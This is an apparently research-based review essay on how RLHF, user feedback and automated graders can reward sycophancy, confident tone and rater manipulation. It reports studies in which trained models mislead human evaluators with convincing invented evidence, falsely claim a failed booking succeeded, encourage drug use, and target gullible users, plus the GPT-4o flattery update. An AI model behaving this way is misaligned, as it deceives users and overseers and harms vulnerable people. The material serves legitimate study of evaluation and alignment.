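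Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (r = 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made answers seem better or better answers seemed more assertive. They tested models from 2023, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current models, which make different errors.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic replies, which tell users what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues found that such replies were common across leading models. The replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, but increased their trust in the model and their preference for it.

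A developer who judged models only by user satisfaction would therefore favour one that left its users worse off in these respects. The effect may be weaker among paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions and have less to gain from being told they are right. Whether training on approval makes models more flattering or assertive is a separate question.

### When the judgement changes before the answer appears

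Carry-over is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to show that earlier exposure changed how a person judged something new. Glickman and Sharot did this in several experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the experiment described earlier, people who saw an AI's verdicts on groups of faces became more likely to judge new groups as sad. Three other groups of 50 participants help to explain why. They saw either the AI's answers or other people's, and the researchers told some of them the wrong source.

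| Who gave the answers | What participants were told | Switched when the answers disagreed | First answers that were "more sad", first and last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7%, 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 50.5%, 55.3% |
| Humans | AI | 31.8% | 49.0%, 54.6% |
| Humans | Human | 11.3% | No significant change |

The label strongly affected immediate influence. Participants switched about 32% of the time when they believed an AI disagreed with them, whoever had really given the answers, and much less often when they believed it was a person. Carry-over depended on both the label and the answers themselves.

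The comparison doesn't prove that an AI is inherently more persuasive than a person, because the AI's answers also gave participants a stronger bias to pick up. The AI called about 65% of groups more sad, while the people whose answers replaced its own did so about 55% of the time. Even when participants thought the AI was human, its answers shifted theirs by about five points. People who rate chatbots normally know that they are reading a machine's output, so their situation is closest to the first row of the table.

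In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made random errors that were just as large on average. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

After working with the biased algorithm, participants overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. The algorithm with random errors caused no significant shift, although its errors were equally large. In a follow-up, 50 people worked for longer and only with the biased algorithm. Their average overestimate reached 5.0 points and tended to grow from block to block.

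Participants' estimates shifted to one side, but a simple check of their average error would have missed this. With the biased algorithm, their average error was 14.7 points, slightly less than the 15.0 they had started with, perhaps because practice compensated for the bias.

Participants also misjudged how much the algorithms had influenced them. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, and that the biased and random ones had influenced them about equally. By both of the researchers' measures, the accurate and biased algorithms had influenced them equally. So raters who sincerely report that a model has not changed their standards may be wrong.

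Glickman and Sharot's last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, for 1.5 seconds at a time. Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

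This experiment is the closest of the three to a rater's work, because the AI offered no verdict and people only looked at its output. But none of the participants in these experiments scored the AI, and all the measurements came soon after exposure. Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long the effects last. For raters, nights, weekends and other projects between sessions could weaken the effect, but months of exposure could strengthen it.

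### Three wrong suggestions that made no difference

A larger experiment, in which people did check answers presented as an AI's, found no effect of the first few answers' accuracy on how people checked later ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared every figure by hand but presented it as an AI's suggestion. Some participants saw three correct suggestions first and others saw three wrong ones. Everyone then checked the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong.

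The two groups did not differ meaningfully on these seven in accuracy, errors missed, or correct figures rejected. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm opinions about AI or examined each figure afresh. In the earlier study of a video recognition system, by contrast, people who first saw its strengths relied on it more.

The null result does not rule out carry-over elsewhere, because several features of the task could explain it. Three suggestions are few compared with the 300 trials in the face experiment. Participants got no feedback on the first three answers, so anyone who missed the errors had no reason to become suspicious. The errors also varied in kind, such as a misspelt number or a figure from the wrong year, and did not all point in one direction. In this respect they resembled the random algorithm in the dot experiment, which also caused no consistent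 shift.

Participants' existing attitudes mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Still, a team of enthusiasts could well give a model higher scores than a team of sceptics.

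Effort also affected the scores. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work mostly changed how readily they rejected suggestions (their criterion, in signal detection terms). A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect.

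A model could benefit from this without persuading anybody. If it writes long, dense answers that take twenty minutes to correct, raters who must explain each rejection may approve more of them. The type of error matters too, because participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only if they understood the reporting rules. If a newer model makes fewer careless slips and its remaining errors are mostly conceptual, raters will miss a larger share of its errors.

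### Learning or distortion?

Some changes in raters are improvements. In the dot experiment, people who worked with the accurate algorithm became better at estimating on their own. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a longer follow-up it fell by 3.6 points. Practice alone does not explain this, because the same people made significantly larger errors when working with the other two algorithms. Similarly, a rater who reads a strong coding model's work for two months may learn to spot bugs, and would then have a good reason to score answers differently than before.

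To distinguish learning from distortion, evaluators need a standard of quality that does not come from the model. Raters can score a set of anchor items before and after working with the model, as long as the set includes answers from other models and cases that the model itself gets wrong. Raters who have learned should move closer to the correct scores throughout the set, while those whose judgement has been distorted will come to favour the model's habits, even where they are wrong. Evaluators still need a comparison group that works with a different model, to account for practice and ordinary drift.

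Overall accuracy can hide the difference. Consider an invented rater who works for some weeks with a model that gives correct answers 90% of the time:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 90% of answers are correct | 79% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are correct | 75% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity | about 1.37 | about 1.12 |

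The rater now judges this model's answers correctly more often than before, but catches only 30% of wrong answers instead of 70%, and does much worse on a weaker model that is right half the time. The rater is somewhat worse at telling good answers from bad ones and much more willing to accept both.

Raters' greater willingness to accept answers from a model that is usually right is partly reasonable. By the formula for the best criterion, a rater who knows that nine in ten answers are correct should accept doubtful ones, if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one. The same habit distorts scores when the rater moves to a weaker model, or when the evaluation is meant to find rare, serious errors. Evaluators should therefore separately report the share of wrong answers that raters catch, and measure it on a set that contains enough wrong answers.

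This approach needs correct scores, which don't exist for many of the qualities that people rate. If a rater comes to prefer a model's habit of breaking every answer into short headed sections, the rater may have discovered that such answers are easier to use, or may only have got used to them. More ratings from the same person can't show which is true. Evaluators would have to measure how well the answers serve their purpose, as Ware and Williams did when they gave students a test. They could give each version to different readers and compare how quickly they find the information or how much they remember the next day.

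## Does training on human approval teach a model to influence its raters?

An assertive tone makes raters miss errors, and flattering replies make users trust a model more. RLHF turns reactions like these into rewards, so a model that sometimes writes assertive or flattering answers may do so more often after training. Teaching a model to change its raters' later judgements is harder, because training would have to reward an answer for scores the raters give later.

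### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

The incentive follows from the formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose one answer is a point worse than another in quality and the two are equally well presented. Raters choose the worse one 27% of the time. Now give the worse answer a confident tone that is worth 1.5 points to raters. Its overall lead is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so:

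probability that a rater prefers the worse answer = σ(0.5) ≈ 62%

A reward model that fits these choices scores the worse answer half a point higher than the better one. Training then multiplies the odds of the worse answer by exp(0.5/λ), under the same idealised formula used earlier for the soothing answers. If the penalty strength λ is 0.25, the odds rise about sevenfold, and a model would go from writing the worse answer 20% of the time to 65%.

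A model gets the most approval by improving both quality and tone, so the incentive does not always make answers worse. It does the most damage when tone is easier to improve than quality, for instance when a model doesn't know the answer but can sound as if it does.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for how much training changes any behaviour. If p is the share of answers that show the behaviour before training, then:

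change in that share = p(1 − p)(A − B) / [pA + (1 − p)B]

A is the average of exp(reward/λ) over answers that show the behaviour, and B is the same average over the other answers. The behaviour becomes more common if A is larger than B. If the model never shows the behaviour, p is zero and stays zero, so this kind of training amplifies behaviour that the model already shows.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers, so training can make flattery more common even when raters penalize crude flattery enough to lower its average reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers are tactful and score 0.4 points higher than a correction, while the tenth grovels and scores 4.6 points lower. On average, agreeing scores 0.1 points lower than correcting. Yet with a λ of 1, training raises the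 share of agreeing answers from 50% to 57%, because it almost eliminates the grovelling answers and makes the tactful ones more common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, agreement became more common as the researchers generated more answers and kept only the one with the highest reward. On the other prompts, it became rarer. Optimising for approval can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on the question.

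Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts λ × log(A/B) from the reward of every agreeing answer whenever A is larger than B. In the confident-tone example, the equivalent penalty would be the half point that the worse answer gained. The correction needs a reliable detector of the unwanted behaviour, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

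### When it pays to change the rater

These calculations assume that raters' tastes stay the same. So does the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices, which has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, remove this assumption. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process adds a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the outside situation s and the person:

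probability of the next situation and the person's next state = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

score = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same answer can therefore earn different scores from the same person at different times, and the model's earlier answers may be the reason.

In an invented example, an honest answer earns 2 points at every step. At the first step, the model can instead give an answer that earns nothing but makes the rater more generous, which adds 1 point to every later score. This works only once. Over H steps, answering honestly at every step earns 2H points, while influencing the rater first and then answering honestly earns 3(H − 1).

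| Number of steps | Honest throughout | Influence first, then honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 |

In the example, influence leads to a higher score only over four or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal strategy changes the person. In the example, that average is 3 after the change and 2 without it.

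RLHF usually has a horizon of one answer, so each answer gets credit only for its own reward. The reward model also stays fixed while the language model trains against it. The influencing answer in the example would get a reward of 0 instead of 2, so training would discourage it. Training would still reward the confident tone, which adds 1.5 points immediately. Training on single answers can therefore select for immediate influence, but selecting for influence that carries over needs a longer horizon.

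Carry-over may still occur as a side effect. Raters who read one model's confident answers for weeks may come to prefer that style, and the next reward model will learn from their choices. Developers could also lengthen the horizon unintentionally. Suppose a company gives two versions of a model to separate groups of raters for a month and keeps the version with the higher average score. A version that makes its raters more generous has an advantage, even if each step of its training rewarded only a single answer.

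A system with a short horizon can still have an incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which a system that looks only one step ahead will choose because it gets a click now, even though it makes users trust later recommendations less. With a longer horizon, the system can learn to avoid clickbait if users' disappointment eventually lowers its reward, but it can also gain other incentives to influence people, like the one in the table.

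The deeper difficulty is deciding whose judgement should count when a person changes. In another of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he became a believer. Showing them to him costs 100 points at first and earns 100 at each later step. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such cases:

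| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Permits any influence the person ends up approving of |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought without the AI | Rules out helping people improve their judgement |
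| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's immediate reaction | Allows clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | One judgement chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every judgement the person could come to hold must rate the AI at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

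They find that each objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They classify RLHF for language models under both the final and myopic objectives, because raters judge an answer after reading it and training ignores what happens later. Their examples are small and invented, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

### An experiment with human evaluators

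Wen and colleagues tested for immediate influence. In one task, a version of the small open model Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

They trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed its two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. This automatic reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as human verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

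Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
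|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column, like the earlier figures repeated in the first row, covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

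In the first row, wrong verdicts increased much more than approval. If the share of correct answers stayed the same, evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers and also rejected more of the correct ones, so training had made the answers harder to judge. The extra acceptances come to about 11% of all answers, and the extra rejections to about 5%.

Evaluators' comments and the models' answers suggest why. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained coding model wrote more tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one case, the program written after training passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the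 full set, compared with 58.3% for the one written before training.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Evaluators spent about the same time on answers from before and after the models were trained, or slightly more on the later ones. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the set-up, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

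### What the models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found problems that made the training much less realistic than it had seemed. During training, the question-answering model saw only the opening of each passage, and the reward models saw no part of the passage. When they asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to answer the question, it judged that about 88% did not. The question-answering model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so giving a plausible argument was almost the only way to earn more reward.

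They reran the passage task with the general reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from about 49% before training to 72% afterwards, whereas in the original experiment reward had risen without any gain in accuracy.

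The rerun does not show that the missing text caused the whole problem. When the critics shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, so the newer model or the different instructions must also have contributed. The critics' definition of the problem is also narrow. It excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, although that is close to what the human evaluators experienced in the original study.

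The critics tested only one of the three set-ups. They found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut off because they were too long for the model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the programming result. A model can become more accurate overall and still be more persuasive when it is wrong, and the critics did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are.

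The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They still considered the result unintended because they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also said that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as intended deception.

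The reply is reasonable about the reward model, because real raters often judge claims they can't check. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that had to answer, which removed the honest way to earn reward. The passage results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF on tasks a model can do, and better evidence about tasks at the limit of its ability, where it often can't find the right answer and raters can't easily tell when it is wrong. The programming results are stronger because most of the problems were complete, but nobody has rerun that experiment with the flaws corrected.

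### Learning from users' reactions

The danger is clearer when a model trains on its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open chat model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in four kinds of conversation:

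- When a user wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, the model learned to encourage it.
- When a flight booking failed, the model learned to say that it had succeeded, because the user could not see the error.
- When a user was unsure whether to do something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When a user asked a political question, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

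In the third case, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model was therefore learning to change the user to earn better ratings later, which is a small example of carry-over. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They also trained over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. Their experiments offer little evidence that longer horizons lead to more manipulation, though the theory predicts it.

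The model also learned to target vulnerable users. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful advice, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It still did this when a different clue in the descriptions identified them. A developer could easily miss this behavior, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of these users.

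Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it made the model look better on safety benchmarks. Another attempt used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but a subtler form of the behaviour remained, as it had when raters punished only grovelling. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

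The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. It shows that if some do, a chatbot can learn to find and exploit them through fairly simple training. Carroll, who co-led this work, is also one of the critics of the Wen experiment. They accept that optimising for approval can reward a model for misleading people, but doubt that the Wen experiment measured how often this happens in standard training with paid annotators.

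### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem appeared in a real product, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

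OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

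The trial with users could not independently check the thumbs-up reward, because it measured much the same thing. If people like flattering answers, both the training and the trial will favour a flattering model. The experts' unease was more useful because they judged the behaviour against a written standard.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people later regret. But training directly on long-term satisfaction would also reward a model for making users easier to satisfy.

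### Users and paid raters

Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, chiefly because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's conversation with the model reveals who they are, what they believe and what they hope to hear, and a memory feature can reveal more. Users also have a personal stake in the answer, while paid raters normally have instructions and a standard to apply.

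The difference shrinks when raters hold their own conversations with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in Bai and colleagues' work. Shapira and colleagues predict that reward models trained on such data will be more sycophantic than those trained on independent raters' judgements, because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. A rater who wrote the prompt probably shares any misconception in it, which gives answers that agree with the prompt an extra advantage. Developers could test this by having both the person who wrote each prompt and an unrelated rater judge the same pairs of answers.

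### How much does preference training add?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, late 2026) suggests that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. The study measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three model families whose developers had published the intermediate versions. After learning to predict text, these models went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitated example answers, and then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Three separate tests checked whether a model gave up correct answers under pressure, whether it echoed users' opinions, and whether it validated users and avoided criticising them.

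Yang and colleagues found that the models were about as sycophantic after imitating the example answers as at the end of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It reduced it in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points on the opinion test. It occurred in one model family after preference training, when the model was learning from tasks with automatically checkable answers.

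These mixed results fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. They also fit Yang and colleagues' measurements of internal activity associated with sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers in the training pairs triggered more of this activity on average than the rejected ones, so the pairs did favour sycophancy. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as pairs, and those examples triggered roughly similar activity.

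Part of the disagreement over where sycophancy comes from is about measurement. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a model held its answer from how far a user's claim moved it. They express both in log odds:

push = lead of the model's answer before the claim − lead after the claim

A model switches to the user's answer only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the lead its original answer had. A push of 3 overturns a lead of 2 but not a lead of 4. Training can therefore make a model change its answers less often simply by making it more confident in them, even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as before.

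Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Models trained only to predict text already deferred to a claim in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers when someone merely objected afterward, whereas every version with later training gave in more often. Yang and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text often abandoned correct answers, but their tests used increasingly forceful rebuttals with reasons and citations. Giving in to a bare objection seems to come from later training, though not specifically from preference training, because models whose only later training was imitating example answers did it too.

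Both studies measured agreement with users, so they provide little evidence on whether training makes a model's errors more persuasive, the question the Wen experiment was designed to test. The largest models they covered had about eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models, already trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers. A small model could have learned to please raters by imitating these examples, before raters scored any of the model's own answers.

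## Are automated graders swayed in the same ways?

To use a language model as a grader, a developer writes a prompt with the task, an answer and usually a rubric, and asks the model for a score. The developer can also give it two answers and ask which is better. A program reads the verdict and sends the next answer in a new prompt. A newer kind of grader, the decision model, writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted verdict.

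The grader's weights stay the same between two such calls and it has no record of the previous answer, so it treats the ten-thousandth answer like the first, apart from some random variation in its output. It can't tire, relax when the checking stops, or grow used to a style over six weeks. Severity, expectations and earlier scores still matter, though, and developers can replace the grader overnight.

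### Strict and lenient graders

Language models differ in severity far more than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. All 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so a developer who compared only correlations would have missed this 219-point difference in severity. On English essays, the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. This exaggerates the contrast because it compares the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people, but the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times as large when measured more fairly, by standard deviation.

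Scoring an essay repeatedly with the same model made the average score more stable but did not reduce its bias. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct for how harshly each model graded reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error therefore came from disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't correct.

Graders can also be harsher on some kinds of answer than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same answers in 23 languages and found higher average scores in languages with less training data. The graders usually picked the better of two answers in any language, but the share of answers scoring above a fixed cut-off differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. More generally, wording can raise an automated score without improving the content.

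### A new version is a new rater

An automated grader's standards can change suddenly when its provider updates the model, whereas human standards can drift over weeks. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score changed by 19 to 133 points in every pair. The largest change came from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, which was stricter. That update would look like a sudden decline in writing on a chart of students' results.

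Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer graders are harsher. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation, and it was unclear whether the new Gemma was harsher or more lenient. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. It failed at turning that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in Mistral's scores.

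In the terms used for human raters, Qwen's change was mostly in severity, while Mistral's scores had lost sensitivity. Recalibration can correct a change in severity but cannot restore lost sensitivity. A developer who tracked only the average score would have seen both models become more lenient.

Rescoring old items, as in trend scoring, can reveal such changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes mixing human-labelled anchor items into those a grader scores while monitoring a product, to tell a changed grader from a worse product. In tests with a real switch between two Gemini models, the method attributed the change to the grader, and not the product, in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs. Anchors also suit automated graders better than people in one way, because a grader without memory can't recognise an item from last week.

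Fixed anchors can miss some grader failures, however. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can lose agreement with people when the answers it scores change. A grader that handles a model's old mistakes well may miss the model's new ones, and if the anchors contain only old mistakes, the grader's scores on them will stay steady.

### Labels that should not matter

A label in the prompt can affect an automated grader much as a reputation would, even though the grader forms no expectations from working with a model. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between the texts in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached invented labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged. A grader that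 ignored the labels would make the same choice both times.

On the stories, swapping the dates changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 16. Labels for the author's education had effects of up to 74 points. The graders also tended to favour texts labelled as human-written over those labelled as written by a language model. Gender and ethnicity labels had only small and inconsistent effects.

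The graders' written explanations did not reliably show what influenced their choices. Three of the six graders never mentioned the dates in either task, and a fourth almost never did. The other two often mentioned them on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points. One of these two, Qwen3-235B, also mentioned the ethnicity labels in 46% of its explanations on those questions, although the labels hardly affected its choices.

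Two features of the design weaken this result. A 1950 date is a fair reason to doubt a scientific explanation, though hardly a fair reason to mark down a short story. The prompt also asked for only a brief reason, so an omission does not prove that the grader would have hidden the influence if asked directly. Still, developers can't rule out a bias just because a grader's explanations don't mention it.

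*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) is a much larger audit of three decision models, Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, covering 702,000 judgements of 9,000 items that tested humour, helpfulness and summary quality. In one test, the researchers told the models that 80% of previous readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, then swapped the figures. The table shows how often the choice changed and, in brackets, how often it changed when an identical request was repeated.

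| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 22.0% (3.2%) | 10.1% (3.0%) | 40.4% (0.1%) |
| Helpfulness | 18.3% (2.6%) | 9.7% (3.2%) | 27.1% (0.0%) |
| Summaries | 16.2% (1.7%) | 12.5% (2.7%) | 34.2% (0.0%) |

Perplexity Decider was the most consistent grader when the same request was repeated, but it was also the most easily swayed by changes in the reported preferences. Repeating a request therefore doesn't test whether a grader resists influence.

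When the models scored single texts, every model gave higher scores on every task with favourable feedback than with unfavourable feedback. The difference was 3 to 21 points on a 100-point scale for feedback from readers, and 1 to 19 for feedback from an earlier automated judge. The models were instructed in the prompt to judge only the text. Using other people's reactions can be reasonable, since laughter is some evidence that a joke is funny, but a grader that repeats what others supposedly thought does not provide the independent opinion that some evaluations need.

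The wording of the question can affect a grader's choice as much as the labels do. When Agrawal and Mamidi asked Clef Flash which of two answers was less helpful, in 68% of pairs it chose the one it had also called more helpful.

Graders may also respond to what a score will be used for, much as Orne's subjects responded to the purpose of a study. *Context Over Content* (2026) kept the answer fixed and added one sentence about consequences to the grader's instructions. The sentence said that low scores would lead to retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The researchers expected the first two consequences to make graders more lenient and the third to make them stricter, but the promise of deployment made them more lenient.

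### Carry-over through the prompt

Earlier judgements can influence a grader if they are still in the prompt, as they often are when a system revises an answer until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the researchers also told the models that the text was a revision and gave an earlier score, chosen at random from scores below the pass mark of 4.

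Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw this note. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71, which cut the share of texts it passed by 22 percentage points. One small Llama model showed no clear change. Calling the text a revision without giving a score generally had a smaller effect. However, the full note also included an attempt number, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the score.

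Telling the grader to ignore the note worked only sometimes. With one text and GPT-4.1, this instruction left the drop about as large as before, and asking for step-by-step analysis made it larger. In a separate test on marketing messages with human labels, an incorrect earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%, and the instruction to ignore it removed that loss on average. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is more reliable than either instruction.

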